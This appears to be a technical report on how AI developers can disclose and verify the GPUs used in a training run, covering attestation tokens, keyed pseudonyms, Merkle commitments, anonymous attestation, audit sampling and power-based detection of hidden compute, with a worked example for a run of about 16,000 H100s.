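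System cards and technical reports for new models can give partial information about hardware. Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 named the chip, its TPU v5p, and described training across several pods of 8,960 chips each in more than one data centre. It did not give the number of pods, so a reader could not calculate the total number of chips.

The EU AI Act separates public disclosure from disclosure to a regulator. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation that covers training compute, training time and energy use, with some exemptions for open-source models. They must give it to the EU's AI Office on request, and the authorities must protect any trade secrets in it. The public receives a summary of the training data, which does not cover hardware. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025.

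Developers use the documentation form in the EU's voluntary Code of Practice to report training time in both hardware-days and calendar days. For the example run, the developer would report about 880,000 H100-days. A regulator can estimate the compute from that figure without receiving a list of devices.

Wan and colleagues found that companies that had signed the code scored slightly higher than those that had not. Most of the difference came from information about matters such as usage policies, so the higher scores are not evidence that signatories publish more about their hardware.

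### How much is already public

A developer could reasonably argue that the size of its fleet is already public. Companies report capital spending to investors, apply for building and power permits, and announce large clusters to attract customers and staff. Satellite images show new data centres and their cooling equipment. In March 2024, Meta announced two clusters of 24,576 GPUs each and a plan to have 350,000 H100s by the end of the year, so competitors could learn these figures without a list of serial numbers.

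A site's power capacity alone can give a rough count of accelerators. If an H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, a site with 46 megawatts can run about 33,000 of them, which is close to the Lincoln–Petersen estimate.

The argument is strongest for companies that own large sites. A satellite image of a cloud provider's building doesn't show which tenant is inside, so a smaller developer that rents its GPUs may have much more to lose from a detailed record. Public sources also describe only capacity, sometimes just planned capacity, and don't show which GPUs trained which model, how often the job failed or what firmware the servers ran.

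A signed device list is also more reliable than an announcement, which may be exaggerated. That reliability makes the list valuable to an inspector, and it is why a competitor would prefer the list to an estimate from satellite images.

If the example developer published "about 16,000 H100s for 54 days", competitors would probably learn little they could not estimate, especially if the developer owns the site. With a list of 16,924 ueids, they could follow the same machines through every later record that lists them.

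## Limiting disclosure while keeping the record checkable

The example developer can hide its 16,924 ueids from the public and still let an auditor check them. It can publish less detail, replace the identifiers, or publish a short value that commits it to the device list now and lets it reveal parts later. Most of these methods work with current hardware, but the most private ones need features that current GPUs lack.

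### A hardware class and a range

The simplest option is a sentence such as "10,000 to 30,000 H100-class GPUs for one to three months". It hides the identifiers, the exact count and the dates from everyone outside the company.

Readers can still estimate the scale of the run. At 40% utilization, the low ends of both ranges give about 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP and the high ends give 9.2 × 10^25, so the run was probably above the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

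The developer should take its ranges from a fixed list that it uses for every model, such as 3,000 to 10,000 and 10,000 to 30,000. If it published "15,500 to 17,500" instead, most readers would guess the middle and be nearly right.

The main drawback is that nobody outside the company can check the range. An outside verifier that has seen the evidence could sign an SCAI statement with a label such as GPU_COUNT_10000_TO_30000. Readers would then rely on the verifier as well as the company.

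### Attestation results without identifiers

A developer could also publish the verifier's result for each node after removing anything that identifies a device. Removing the ueid is not enough. In the sample token by Kostal and colleagues, all of these could identify a server, VM or GPU, or link the token to other records:

- the platform instance ID and the VM's assigned ID
- the GPU's attestation public key, and the ueid inside the entry about matching firmware
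- the VM's temporary public keys, and the field that holds the VM's own data in the processor report
- the certificates' expiry times, which the token gives to the second
- the client's nonce, which contains the date and time of the request, and an ID for the relying party
- the optional copy of the raw evidence, which would restore much of what the developer had removed

The record can keep the chip design, manufacturer, debug status and pass or fail result, which show that some GPU of a known design passed attestation on some server. But the 2,048 reduced results could be almost identical, so a reader couldn't tell whether they came from 2,048 nodes or from one node that the developer attested 2,048 times. Readers also couldn't check whether the manufacturer later revoked the key of any of these GPUs.

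The developer can't delete the fields without invalidating the verifier's signature, which covers the whole token, so the verifier has to sign a second, shorter token. Kostal and colleagues make the attestation key and raw evidence optional, but they do not mark the platform instance ID or VM ID as optional, so a token without those IDs may not conform to their draft.

SLSA has a format for an even shorter result, the verification summary attestation. The verifier examines the provenance and supporting evidence, then signs a statement giving the checkpoint's digest, the policy applied, the time, and "PASSED" or "FAILED". The format is partly meant to let producers keep their build pipelines confidential, for example to avoid naming a supplier. Verifiers can add their own result labels and could use one to state a minimum node count.

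The summary can include a list of the attestations that the verifier used, but the list must then contain every attestation, with a digest for each. A list of 2,113 node results would reveal the number of nodes, so the verifier should leave the list out of a public summary. The format is ready to use now if the developer can find a verifier that its readers trust.

### Pseudonyms for one run

Readers can count devices again if each GPU has a pseudonym that replaces its ueid throughout the record. Using a plain hash of the ueid as the pseudonym gives little protection.

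Anyone with a list of ueids can hash each one and look for matches. A cloud provider can collect such a list for its own GPUs, and NVIDIA's verification service receives the identities of the GPUs it checks. One processor core can compute at least a million SHA-256 hashes per second, so testing ten million GPUs would take ten seconds at most.

Someone without a list might be able to guess the numbers. There are 10^48 possible 48-digit numbers, which is far too many to try, but a manufacturer's numbers may follow a pattern. If 36 of the digits were the same on every GPU, the other 12 would leave 10^12 possibilities. A machine that computes a billion hashes per second could try them all in about 17 minutes.

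A plain hash fails even if nobody reverses it, because the same GPU has the same hash in every record. A competitor could compare hashes from two runs and make the same fleet-size estimate as with the original ueids.

Adding a random salt to each entry fixes both problems. The developer hashes the ueid together with a long random number, the salt, and keeps the salt private. *Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens* (Fett, Yasuda and Campbell) recommends at least 128 random bits, chosen independently for each item so that revealing one salt does not help anyone guess another. At a billion guesses per second, trying every 128-bit salt would take about 10^22 years.

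But a GPU with two entries, perhaps because its node left the run and came back, gets two unrelated values, so a reader would count it twice. A keyed hash avoids this. The developer creates one secret key for the run and combines it with each ueid, using a standard function such as HMAC. Each GPU then has one pseudonym throughout the run and a different one in the next run, which has a new key.

| Method | Who can match a value to a known ueid | Same GPU, two entries in one run | Same GPU, two runs |
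|---|---|---|---|
| Plain hash | Anyone | Values match | Values match |
| Keyed hash, one key per run | Anyone with the key | Values match | Values differ |
| Hash with a salt for each entry | Anyone with that entry's salt | Values differ | Values differ |

A keyed pseudonym is harder to verify. An auditor needs the key to check one GPU, but with the key and a list of ueids could also identify all the others. A verifiable random function solves this problem because it works like a keyed hash but also produces a proof for each output, which anyone can check with a public key.

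Whoever assigns the pseudonyms could cheat by giving one GPU two of them. An outside verifier or measured software in the controller's confidential VM should therefore assign them, because both can read the ueid in the evidence.

The developer can do all of this now. The pseudonyms hide the ueids from readers but not from the verification service. Readers can still see how many devices took part, when each one joined and left, and which eight shared a node. Knowing which GPUs shared a node can let a customer infer more than the developer meant to disclose. If a customer learns the ueid of one GPU in two different runs, and the GPU was in a node of eight each time, its seven neighbours were probably the same in both runs.

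### Committing to the manifest with a Merkle tree

A commitment lets the developer fix the whole device list without publishing any of it. The usual method for a long list is a Merkle tree. For a list of 16,384 GPUs, the developer would build the tree as follows:

1. Hash each entry together with its own random salt, which gives 16,384 hashes.
2. Join neighbouring hashes in pairs and hash each pair, which leaves 8,192.
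3. Keep pairing and hashing until one hash is left. This takes 14 rounds of pairing in total.

The final hash, called the root, is 32 bytes long with SHA-256. Changing any entry changes the root. The software should add one prefix to entries and a different prefix to pairs of hashes before hashing them, so that nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as an entry.

SLSA's byproducts field takes file digests, so a Merkle root can't be recorded there directly. The developer can save the root and the rules for building the tree in a small file, then list that file in the provenance. The developer must sign the provenance before an auditor chooses which entries to see. Otherwise, it could change the entries once it knows which ones the auditor will check.

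Suppose the auditor asks about GPU 3 in node 17. If the GPUs in a node and the entries in the tree are both numbered from zero, this is entry 131. The developer sends:

```
entry      ueid, node n0017, GPU 3, dates, digest of the signed report
salt       128 random bits
position   131
proof       1. hash of entry 130
            2. hash covering entries 128 to 129
            3. hash covering entries 132 to 135
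            4. hash covering entries 136 to 143
            ...
           14. hash covering entries 8,192 to 16,383
```

The auditor hashes the entry with its salt, then combines the result with the hash of entry 130, then with the next hash, and so on. After 14 steps, the result should equal the published root. The 14 hashes take up 448 bytes and reveal none of the other 16,383 entries.

A match proves that the developer included this entry in its list. The auditor still has to check the GPU's signed report to find out whether the entry is true.

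#### What the tree's shape reveals

In an ordered list, position 131 shows that the GPU was in node 17. Shuffling the entries before building the tree hides this.

A proof's length reveals the approximate size of the list, since 14 hashes allow at most 16,384 entries. The example run used 16,924 distinct GPUs, so a full list needs another level. Some software attaches a smaller tree for the extra 540 entries. Proofs for those entries would have 6 to 11 hashes, while the others would have 15. Someone with several proofs could work out the exact total.

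The developer can prevent this by padding the tree with dummy entries to a fixed size. A tree with 32,768 places would have 15,844 dummies, and every proof would have 15 hashes, or 480 bytes. If the developer used 131,072 places for every run, proofs would grow to only 544 bytes, and a reader could learn only that upper limit from their length.

Each dummy should be a salted hash of the word "empty", so that the developer can reveal the salt on request and show that the entry is a dummy. If the dummies were random values, the developer could claim that a GPU entry it wanted to hide was a dummy, and an auditor couldn't prove otherwise.

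The same method works for a longer list. If every restart adds a new entry for each node, the example run has about 956,000 entries. These fit in a tree with 20 levels, and each proof is 640 bytes.

#### Showing that a device is absent

Sorting the entries by pseudonym hides the original order as well as shuffling does, and it also lets the developer prove that a GPU is not on the list. If an official asks whether the run used a particular stolen GPU, the developer computes the pseudonym that GPU would have had and proves it with the verifiable random function. The developer then opens the entries just before and after where that pseudonym would appear. If those two entries are adjacent, the GPU is not in the manifest.

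Duplicates would also be next to each other. The auditor has to confirm that the list is in order, which it can do by reading all the pseudonyms without seeing any UEIDs.

Merkle trees need only ordinary software and lose no evidence as long as the developer keeps the entries, salts and signed reports. The salts for 16,924 GPUs take up only about 271 kilobytes, but without them the developer can't prove that any entry matches the tree. A tree also can't prove that the developer listed every GPU it used.

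### Selective-disclosure tokens

A selective-disclosure token is more convenient than a tree for a single attestation result with a few sensitive fields. The main format is the Selective Disclosure JSON Web Token (SD-JWT), which Fett and colleagues published as a proposed IETF standard in November 2025.

To make a token for node 17, the verifier replaces each field that the developer may want to hide with a salted hash, then signs the result. It gives the developer the salts, field names and values separately. The developer sends a reader the signed token, along with the salt, name and value of each field it wants to reveal. The reader hashes each set and checks that the hash appears in the token. The signature stays valid whichever fields the developer leaves out, so the verifier doesn't have to sign a new token for every reader.

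The verifier decides which fields the developer can hide. Fett and colleagues forbid hiding anything that a reader needs to judge a token's validity, such as its issuer or expiry date. In a training record, the verifier should also keep the pass-or-fail result, the debug status and the run ID visible, because a developer could otherwise conceal a failure.

Readers can count the hashes even though they can't see the names of hidden fields. If the verifier added a firmware-warning field only to nodes with old firmware, the extra hash would reveal which nodes those are. In such cases, Fett and colleagues recommend decoy hashes, which serve the same purpose as the dummy entries in a Merkle tree.

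The format becomes bulky for a whole cluster because every token contains all its hashes. With one hidden ueid for each of 16,384 GPUs, the hashes alone would take about 700 kilobytes as text. One token per node is more practical, and the developer can put the tokens' digests in the Merkle tree.

Companies can pass a token along a supply chain and remove more values at each step. A customer of the example developer could forward the result for node 17 to its own customers without the driver version. But the customer could also forward everything to a competitor, and the signature would make the leak more convincing. The standard has an optional feature that requires the presenter to prove it holds a particular private key, but this helps only if the next reader asks for that proof.

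Two readers who compare their tokens can tell that they have the same one, even if they were shown different fields. This is a serious weakness for personal identity documents, and Fett and colleagues suggest issuing several copies with new salts and rounded dates. It matters less for a training record, since both readers already know which run the token describes. The developer mainly needs to keep readers from linking different runs, and new tokens with new salts do that unless the visible fields are distinctive enough to link the runs.

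The IETF's *The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)* describes a simpler arrangement, in which a group of claims is stored outside the signed token and the token contains a digest of the group. The developer could then withhold the whole group. If the group contained only a few predictable claims, someone could guess them and check the guess against the digest, so the group should also include a random value.

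The SD-JWT standard is finished, but a developer needs a verifier that issues tokens in this format. *SPICE SD-CWT* (Prorock, Steele et al., 2025) is a draft equivalent for attestation systems that use CBOR, a compact binary format.

### Group keys and anonymous attestation

A verifier that issues pseudonyms or selective-disclosure tokens still sees every device's identity. Group keys can hide those identities from the verifier too. AMD's VLEK, a single key shared by a cloud provider's whole fleet, is a basic group key that works today, but readers of the record can't use it to count servers.

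Direct anonymous attestation (DAA) gives each device its own private key and gives the whole group one public key. Birkholz, Newton and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Anonymous Attestation for the Remote Attestation Procedures Architecture*, describe these steps:

1. The device sends ordinary evidence, which identifies it, to an organisation called the DAA issuer.
2. The issuer checks the evidence and uses the group's private key to create a credential for the device.
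3. Whenever the device signs new evidence, it randomizes the credential so that it looks different each time.
4. The verifier checks the evidence with the group's public key and learns only that a member of the group signed it.

The issuer knows which device received each credential but can't recognize the credential after the device randomizes it. Even if the issuer and verifier share their records, they can't identify the signer.

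The group has to be large. A group of all H100s would hide the example developer well, but if the developer had a group to itself, every signature would identify the company. The evidence must not identify the device either, so the signed report cannot include a ueid.

Revocation is difficult because a verifier can't look up the certificate of a device it can't identify. If a stolen private key becomes public, verifiers can test whether a signature was made with it. For stolen keys that remain secret, Intel's Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID) uses a list of suspicious signatures, and each device has to prove that it made none of them. With 100 signatures on the list, the example's 2,048 nodes would have to rule out 204,800 node-signature pairs in one pass over the cluster.

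Intel ran EPID commercially, giving each processor a unique signing key that belonged to a group. Intel's online service confirmed that signatures came from a valid group. Intel then dropped EPID from its main server line, starting with the newest third-generation Xeon Scalable processors. According to Intel, data-centre customers had moved to ordinary signatures for more control and less dependence on Intel's infrastructure. Intel closed the EPID attestation service on 2 April 2025.

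NVIDIA's GPUs do not offer anonymous attestation. An H100's attestation report is tied to a certificate for that one GPU, and the token format by Kostal and colleagues has no anonymous mode for GPUs. Birkholz and colleagues last revised their Direct Anonymous Attestation (DAA) draft in March 2026, and it expired in September without becoming a standard.

A developer could set up something similar in software. An outside issuer would check a node's GPU evidence once, then give an anonymous credential to the node's VM. But the signing key would be in the VM's memory, where the memory-bus attacks could expose it.

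### Detecting a device counted twice

If nodes sign reports with complete anonymity, readers cannot verify how many nodes there are. A developer with 1,024 nodes could claim 2,048 by having each node sign two reports. All 2,048 signatures would be valid, and no reader could tell that any two came from the same node.

A pseudonym that stays the same within a run and changes between runs solves this part of the problem. Many DAA schemes support this with a value called a basename. Anyone can link two signatures from one device if they use the same basename, but not otherwise. If every node had to use the run ID as its basename, the dishonest developer's record would contain only 1,024 pseudonyms, each appearing twice. Keyed hashes give the same result on current hardware, as long as readers trust whoever assigns them.

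Neither method reveals whether the same GPU is listed in two runs at the same time. If the records for run A and run B both list the same GPU for the first week of March, it has a different pseudonym in each record, so nobody notices the overlap.

A regulator could deal with this by asking for a second set of pseudonyms based on the calendar month. Every developer would use the same monthly value, so a GPU would have one pseudonym across all the records for March and a new one in April. The regulator could link runs within each month and estimate fleet sizes, but it could not follow a GPU from one month to the next. If the pseudonyms were keyed hashes, however, the regulator would probably hold the monthly keys and could use them with a register of GPUs to identify every device. Only anonymous signatures from the hardware would also protect the developer from the regulator.

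### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a reader that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. In the example, the developer could publish the Merkle root and prove that the tree contains at least 2,000 nodes with passing results, that no two have the same identifier, and that none of their GPUs is on a list of revoked devices. The reader would learn neither the exact count nor any of the pseudonyms.

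The amount of computation needed depends on how many calculations the proof has to cover. Rebuilding the tree for 16,384 entries takes 32,767 hashes. Checking the GPUs' own evidence adds at least three signatures per GPU (on its device certificate, its attestation certificate and its report), or at least 49,152 in total.

Proofs about ordinary signatures and hashes are slow to generate. The GPU key in the sample token by Kostal and colleagues uses P-384 signatures, whose arithmetic does not match that of most proof systems. SHA-256 also takes far more work inside a proof than hash functions designed for proofs. The developer could avoid proving most of the signatures by having an outside verifier check the evidence and sign the root. The proof would then cover only that one signature and the hashes.

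A finished proof can range from a few hundred bytes to a few hundred kilobytes, depending on the method, and takes much less time to check than to make. Timings for other programs are a poor guide to how long the developer would need, because the hash function, signature type and proof system all affect speed. It would be sensible to time a proof for one node before promising one for the cluster.

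A confidential VM could do the same job with far fewer resources. A measured program would read the manifest, count the nodes and sign the total. Readers would have to trust the processor, but most of the claims in the manifest already depend on that.

A zero-knowledge proof is most useful when a reader trusts the GPUs' keys but not the server processors' keys, which is reasonable after the attacks on Intel and AMD. The proof would have to cover the GPUs' own signatures, so it would be the version that needs more computation. It would show that enough different GPUs had signed reports, but not that those GPUs had trained the model.

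### A release plan for the example run

The example developer can combine several of these methods so that each recipient gets only what it needs. Every recipient's copy should verify against the same Merkle root in the public provenance. If the developer gave a customer and a regulator different device lists, at least one list would not match that root.

The example predicate given earlier reveals too much for public release. The hardware profile's name includes the node count, an extension field and two annotations give further counts, and the version entries show when the engineers upgraded the driver. For the public copy, the developer should:

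- rename the profile to something like "profile-c", which readers can still compare with an expected value
- remove the counts, the number of spare nodes, the version entries and the optional start and finish times
- give the two VM images neutral names that don't mention the driver upgrade
- list the commitment file in place of the manifest

| Recipient | What the developer provides | What stays hidden | What the recipient can check |
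|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Hardware class, ranges for the count and duration, Merkle root, verifier's summary | Identifiers, exact count, dates, versions, layout | The signatures, and that a named verifier passed the run |
| Customer under contract | Exact count and dates, and a reduced result for each node with pseudonyms for this run | ueids, server and VM identifiers, driver versions | That the pseudonyms are all different and the results belong to the published root |
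| Auditor | All pseudonyms, plus the full entries, salts and signed reports for devices it chooses | ueids of the other devices | GPU signatures, NVLink domains, and the order of the tree |
| Regulator | Monthly pseudonyms and answers to specific questions, or the full manifest if the law requires it | ueids, unless the regulator has the monthly keys or the full manifest | Overlaps with other developers' runs and matches with official registers |

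The contract should forbid customers from forwarding the results, because they are technically able to do so. It can also require the developer to tell customers if a GPU used to train their model later turns out to be defective. The developer can search its own manifest for the GPU's ueid, so customers never need the ueid themselves.

The auditor should choose which entries to open after the developer has signed the root. The number it needs to open depends on how many false entries it is willing to miss. The auditor could read the evidence on the developer's premises and take away only its conclusions. Fett and colleagues similarly advise readers to delete tokens after checking them, unless the law or an audit requires a copy.

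The regulator also has to protect the manifests it receives. Baker and colleagues warn that verification can compromise sensitive information, and they propose, among other measures, building small computing clusters that both sides can physically secure. A regulator could compare manifests on such a cluster and keep only the list of conflicts.

The developer should start with the least detail that each recipient will accept, because it cannot take back what it has published. It can release more later. For example, once it has retired the cluster, the ueids reveal little about its current fleet, and it could publish the entries and salts so that anyone can check the entries.

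## Checking a record for a multi-thousand-GPU run

Most people who download the example checkpoint only need to confirm that they have the right file and that an accepted platform signed its provenance. Software can do both checks automatically. An auditor with access to the manifest can also check individual GPUs and the hours they ran.

### The checks in order

| Check | What the verifier does | Sign of failure |
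|---|---|---|
| 1. Checkpoint digest | Hashes each checkpoint file and looks for the digest in the statement's subject | A digest does not match, or a file that the model loads has no entry |
| 2. Signature and signer | Verifies the signature and predicate type, then looks up the signing key together with builder.id | The signature is invalid, or the pair is not on the accepted list |
| 3. Policy | Compares builder.id, the build type and the external parameters with expected values | The ID is for ordinary mode where the policy requires Protected PCIe, or a parameter is unfamiliar |
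| 4. Manifest digest | Hashes the manifest or commitment file and compares the result with the provenance | The developer has supplied a different version |
| 5. Opened entries | Picks entries at random and checks their Merkle proofs | A proof does not lead to the published root, or the developer cannot produce the entry, salt or signed report |
| 6. Certificate chains | Follows each device's certificates to its own copy of the manufacturer's root and checks for revocation | The chain is broken, the key is revoked, or the ueid belongs to another device |
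| 7. Nonces and times | Compares each report with the outside verifier's log of nonces | Two reports share a nonce that should be unique, or a report is too old for its interval |
| 8. Membership intervals | Sorts all the intervals by device and by training step | A GPU is in two nodes at once, or no node worked on some of the steps |
| 9. Totals | Adds up the devices and GPU-hours | The totals do not fit the stated counts or compute |

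The first three checks need only the checkpoint, the public provenance and the reader's policy. SLSA's *Build*, a guide to verifying artifacts, lists the signature check before the digest check, but the order does not matter if the software rejects the checkpoint when either check fails.

The guide describes the accepted list as a map from each pair of signing key and builder.id to the highest SLSA level the reader trusts that pair for. A reader can trust a platform only up to level 2 even if the platform claims level 3. If the key is recognised but the pair is missing from the map, the default is level 1, so a regulator's software should require a minimum level, not just a successful lookup.

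A new reader may not know what values to expect in the third check. One option in the guide is to accept the first release and raise an alert if a later one differs. That would catch an unannounced move to another cluster but would not show that the first cluster was acceptable. The developer can also publish the expected values through an authenticated channel, ideally with two people approving every change.

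A model repository could run these checks when a developer uploads a checkpoint, and users could repeat them after downloading it. SLSA also describes monitors, services that check many packages and publish the results.

Even level 3 does not protect against a malicious insider who compromises the build platform. In the example, the developer's own staff run the platform, so a reader who distrusts the developer still needs the remaining checks.

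Checks 8 and 9 must cover the whole manifest. If one GPU appears in two entries, a random sample of 299 from about 17,000 entries would include both entries only about three times in 10,000. Software can compare all the intervals using pseudonyms.

### How many entries to open

Suppose a fraction p of the entries are false. The auditor wants a 95% chance of opening at least one of them, so the chance of opening only true entries must be 5% or less:

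```
chance that one random entry is true       = 1 − p
chance that n random entries are all true  = (1 − p)^n
smallest n for 95% detection               = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), rounded up

1% false:    ln(0.05) / ln(0.99)   = 298.1     → 299 entries
0.1% false:  ln(0.05) / ln(0.999)  = 2,994.2   → 2,995 entries
```

The formula assumes the auditor might pick the same entry twice. Without repeats, an auditor checking a list of 16,924 GPUs needs to open about 296 entries in the first case and 2,730 in the second. The number therefore depends much more on the share of false entries than on the length of the list.

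*Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession* (Ateniese et al.) uses the same approach to check whether a storage company still has a customer's file. If the company has corrupted at least 1% of a file with a million blocks, checking 460 random blocks detects the corruption with more than 99% probability. With each challenge, the customer sends a new random key that determines which blocks to check, so the company cannot predict which blocks it will be asked about.

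The auditor can select manifest entries in the same way, with a key created after the developer has signed the Merkle root.

If all 299 entries pass, the auditor can be 95% confident that less than 1% of the list is false. Entries for up to 169 of the 16,924 GPUs could still be false. To have a 95% chance of finding one particular false entry, the auditor would have to check 95% of the list, or 16,078 entries.

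False entries may also come in groups. Someone who invents a node invents all eight of its GPUs, so opening all eight adds little to the chance of finding the fake. If 21 of the 2,113 nodes were invented, opening 38 complete nodes would cover 304 GPUs but find a fake only about 32% of the time. An auditor worried about invented nodes should open one GPU in each of 299 randomly chosen nodes.

In the United States, auditors of public companies follow *AS 2315*, a sampling standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). It directs them to examine an item individually when they cannot justify the risk of leaving it to a sample. In the example, the auditor could check every entry for the 65 replacement nodes and 20 replacement GPUs, where mistakes are more likely, and sample the rest.

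The calculation assumes that the auditor will recognise a false entry after opening it. The PCAOB warns that an auditor may examine a document and still miss the error in it, in which case examining every item would not help. If 1% of entries were false and the auditor recognised only half of the false ones, they would need to open 598 entries. If someone forged the evidence with a stolen processor key or relayed it from another machine, the auditor might recognise none of the false entries, however many they opened.

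If the developer says it has lost the signed report for a chosen entry, the auditor should count that entry as false unless other evidence supports it. Otherwise, the developer could hide false entries by claiming to have lost their reports. The PCAOB similarly asks auditors to consider whether their conclusion would change if the missing items were wrong, and what the reason they are missing suggests about the company's integrity.

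If the auditor finds two false entries among 299, the same rate across the full list would mean about 113 GPUs with false entries. The auditor also has to ask why the entries are false, because a typing error may be isolated, but a fabricated report casts doubt on the entries nobody checked.

Sampling mainly protects the developer's ueids. An ordinary computer could check the three signatures for every GPU in minutes, so an auditor working on the developer's premises could check the whole list.

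### Finding GPUs that the list omits

Sampling entries from the manifest tests whether they are correct, but it cannot show that the list is complete. If the developer leaves out 1,000 GPUs and lists the rest accurately, an auditor could check every entry and find nothing wrong.

Financial auditors have the same difficulty. According to the PCAOB, an auditor looking for omitted items has to sample from a source that includes them. To find unrecorded debts, for example, the auditor can start with later payments and check the accounts for matching entries.

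For the example run, an inspector could start with the chips, either by taking a list of GPUs from the manufacturer's sales records or by choosing machines at random on the data-centre floor, and ask the developer what each one did during the 54 days. If 1% of the GPUs had done undeclared work, a random sample of 299 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The inspector would still need a way to recognise undeclared work, because a GPU's identity does not show what it computed.

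Baker and colleagues divide this problem into accounting for all use of known data centres and making sure that nobody has hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips. An inventory of one building helps only with the first task.

Once the inspector has an inventory, the developer must account for every GPU-hour. In the earlier example of a developer with 20,000 GPUs, the training run left 3,616 of them unused, which leaves 4.7 million GPU-hours to explain. The developer might say that those GPUs were idle or answering customers' requests. The manifest cannot confirm this, but physical measurements might.

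#### What a power meter can exclude

A power meter outside the developer's control could help check the record, because every operation uses energy. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much hidden work a perfect meter could not rule out. Very different amounts of work can produce the same reading, because the energy per operation depends on the number format, the data and the clock speed. On an NVIDIA A100, 16-bit operations took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules each.

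They measured hidden work as a share of what the GPU could do at full speed in the declared format. In their experiments, a GPU did hidden work equal to at least 0.41 of that capacity while using no more energy than in an honest run. Their theoretical upper limit is 1.16, which exceeds 1 because hidden work may use a faster format than the declared one.

Rerunning the declared work on trusted hardware would lower the limit to 0.34, but only if the verifier could also observe the clock speed, and no method for that is ready to deploy. The lowest figure, 0.059, also requires assumptions about the type of hidden work and the GPU's idle power. All the figures hold only if the declared work ran. Kimpson and colleagues give no estimate for a whole facility.

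The limit is weakest when declared work uses about 42% of the GPU's capacity, close to the example run's 40%. If the A100 figures applied to the example's H100s and the hidden work were also 16-bit, the meter could not rule out any amount of hidden work up to the full remaining 60%. That is about 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP, more than the declared run used. A real hidden job would probably achieve less, but a power total alone is still a poor check on this run.

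A meter may be better at detecting the rhythm of training. At every step, GPUs draw more power while they calculate and less while they exchange results. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested software that follows this rhythm as it speeds up or slows down. It detected at least 96% of training runs that the operator did not try to hide, with a 1% false-alarm rate. Over a day, it detected at least 87% of runs that used the strongest evasion tested. In small-scale training, that evasion required 93 to 267% more compute to reach the same loss.

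All of the power traces were simulated, and other workloads with a similar rhythm can also trigger the detector. The search covered cycles between 0.3 and 1.7 per second, but the example run's six-second steps repeat about 0.17 times per second, so an inspector would have to extend the search to lower frequencies to find a similar hidden run. The method would be most useful in a building where the developer claims to do no training.

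#### Comparing supply current with declared work

Kimpson (2026) tested a more specific check in the November preprint *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*. The operator declares what a GPU does, the verifier records the current during that work, and a monitor later raises an alarm if the current looks different. The verifier does not need examples of forbidden work to set up the monitor.

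The experiment used one NVIDIA H200. A clip-on probe around its auxiliary power cable took about 200,000 readings per second, and the dataset contains 23.4 hours of recordings. The declared work was idling, reading prompts with a language model, and generating replies. All the AI work used a model with 168 million parameters.

Kimpson divided the recordings into five-second windows and described each with 25 features. Using only recordings of declared work, he fitted an isolation forest, a model that gives unusual data a high score. He set the alarm threshold using separate recordings of declared work, and the monitor raised an alarm when three of five consecutive windows scored above it.

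The check flagged at least 99.9% of training windows, including windows from five kinds of disguised training. It also detected all 188 scored episodes of training mixed with inference on a separate test day, with a median delay of three seconds. However, 47 of those episodes began while an alarm was already active, so their detections are weaker evidence that the check works.

The monitor raised one false alarm during 8.8 hours of declared work on the test day. Only about half an hour of that time was inference, so the experiment provides little evidence about false alarms on a busy server. If each of the 16,384 GPUs in the example had the same overall rate, inspectors would receive nearly 1,900 false alarms an hour.

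The result also depends on the reference recordings. When Kimpson left idling out of them, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of idle time, which made the mistake obvious. But if training had contaminated the recordings, the monitor could miss hidden training without raising any alarms on declared work. He recommends recording under supervision on several days and testing the monitor with known training that resembles the declared work as closely as possible. Testing only with ordinary training is not enough, because it is too easy to detect.

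An alarm means only that the work differs from the declaration. The monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time during undeclared non-AI work, so inspectors would treat an alarm as a reason to investigate, not as proof that someone is training a model.

For the example developer, the method could help check the 3,616 GPUs outside the run if the developer declares them idle or serving customers. It has not been shown to work for the run itself, because the declared work in the experiment never included training. The study also doesn't show whether current measurements could distinguish the declared training run from another one, or whether a single probe could monitor several GPUs.

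### Checking the record years later

A regulator may open the example record five years after the run, when many certificates will have expired. Expiry alone does not invalidate an old signature. The documentation for a signature-checking library on docs.rs describes the usual procedure, which is to establish when the signature was made and then check that the certificate was valid at that time.

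The developer can send a digest of the evidence to an independent timestamping service, which signs the digest together with the time, so that the regulator does not have to rely on the developer's own dates. Each report must have been produced after the verifier generated its nonce and before the service signed the digest. If the developer timestamps the day's evidence every night, the regulator can date each report to within a day.

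A certificate revoked after the run is harder to judge. If the manufacturer revoked it because the owner retired the GPU, the old evidence is still sound. If it was revoked because someone extracted the key, the regulator needs to know when that happened, but often nobody knows. A saved reply from the revocation service can show that the certificate was in good standing during the run, but not that the key was still secret, so the regulator should check the certificate's current status as well as the saved reply.

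A manufacturer may also withdraw the reference values for old firmware. Without them, a verifier cannot tell whether a measurement came from official firmware. Even with a saved copy of the values, the regulator has to ask why the manufacturer withdrew them, because genuine firmware can have a flaw discovered after the run.

The verification service itself may no longer exist. Intel's closure of its EPID attestation service in 2025 shows that this can happen within the useful life of a record. Old tokens remain readable if the developer has kept the service's public keys, but checking how the service reached its verdict requires the original evidence. The developer should archive these items during the run:

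- the signed GPU, switch and processor reports, with their complete certificate chains
- dated and signed replies from the revocation services
- the reference values, with the manufacturers' signatures
- the verifier's tokens, signing certificates, policy and software version
- the outside verifier's log of when it issued each nonce
- the membership log, the step log and the hashes of intermediate checkpoints
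- the VM images, so that someone can examine what a launch measurement refers to
- the manifest, salts and rules for rebuilding the Merkle tree
- the software needed to read and check all of these files

The timestamps also need to be renewed before their certificates expire or their signature methods weaken. To renew them, the developer should have a new service stamp the evidence and the old timestamps together. A second copy of the archive, perhaps encrypted and held by an auditor, would protect the evidence if the developer closed or had an incentive to discard its own copy.

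### A record that fails two checks

Suppose the auditor receives a faulty version of the example record. The signatures, manifest digest and opened entries all pass. But when the auditor's software sorts the intervals, it finds the same ueid in nodes 17 and 912 throughout attempt 179, from 14:05 to 19:48 on day 21. A GPU cannot be in two servers at once, but several mistakes could produce this result.

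| Possible cause | What the auditor would find |
|---|---|
| Technicians moved the GPU from node 912 to node 17, and the log reused node 912's old report | Node 912's report has a nonce from before the move |
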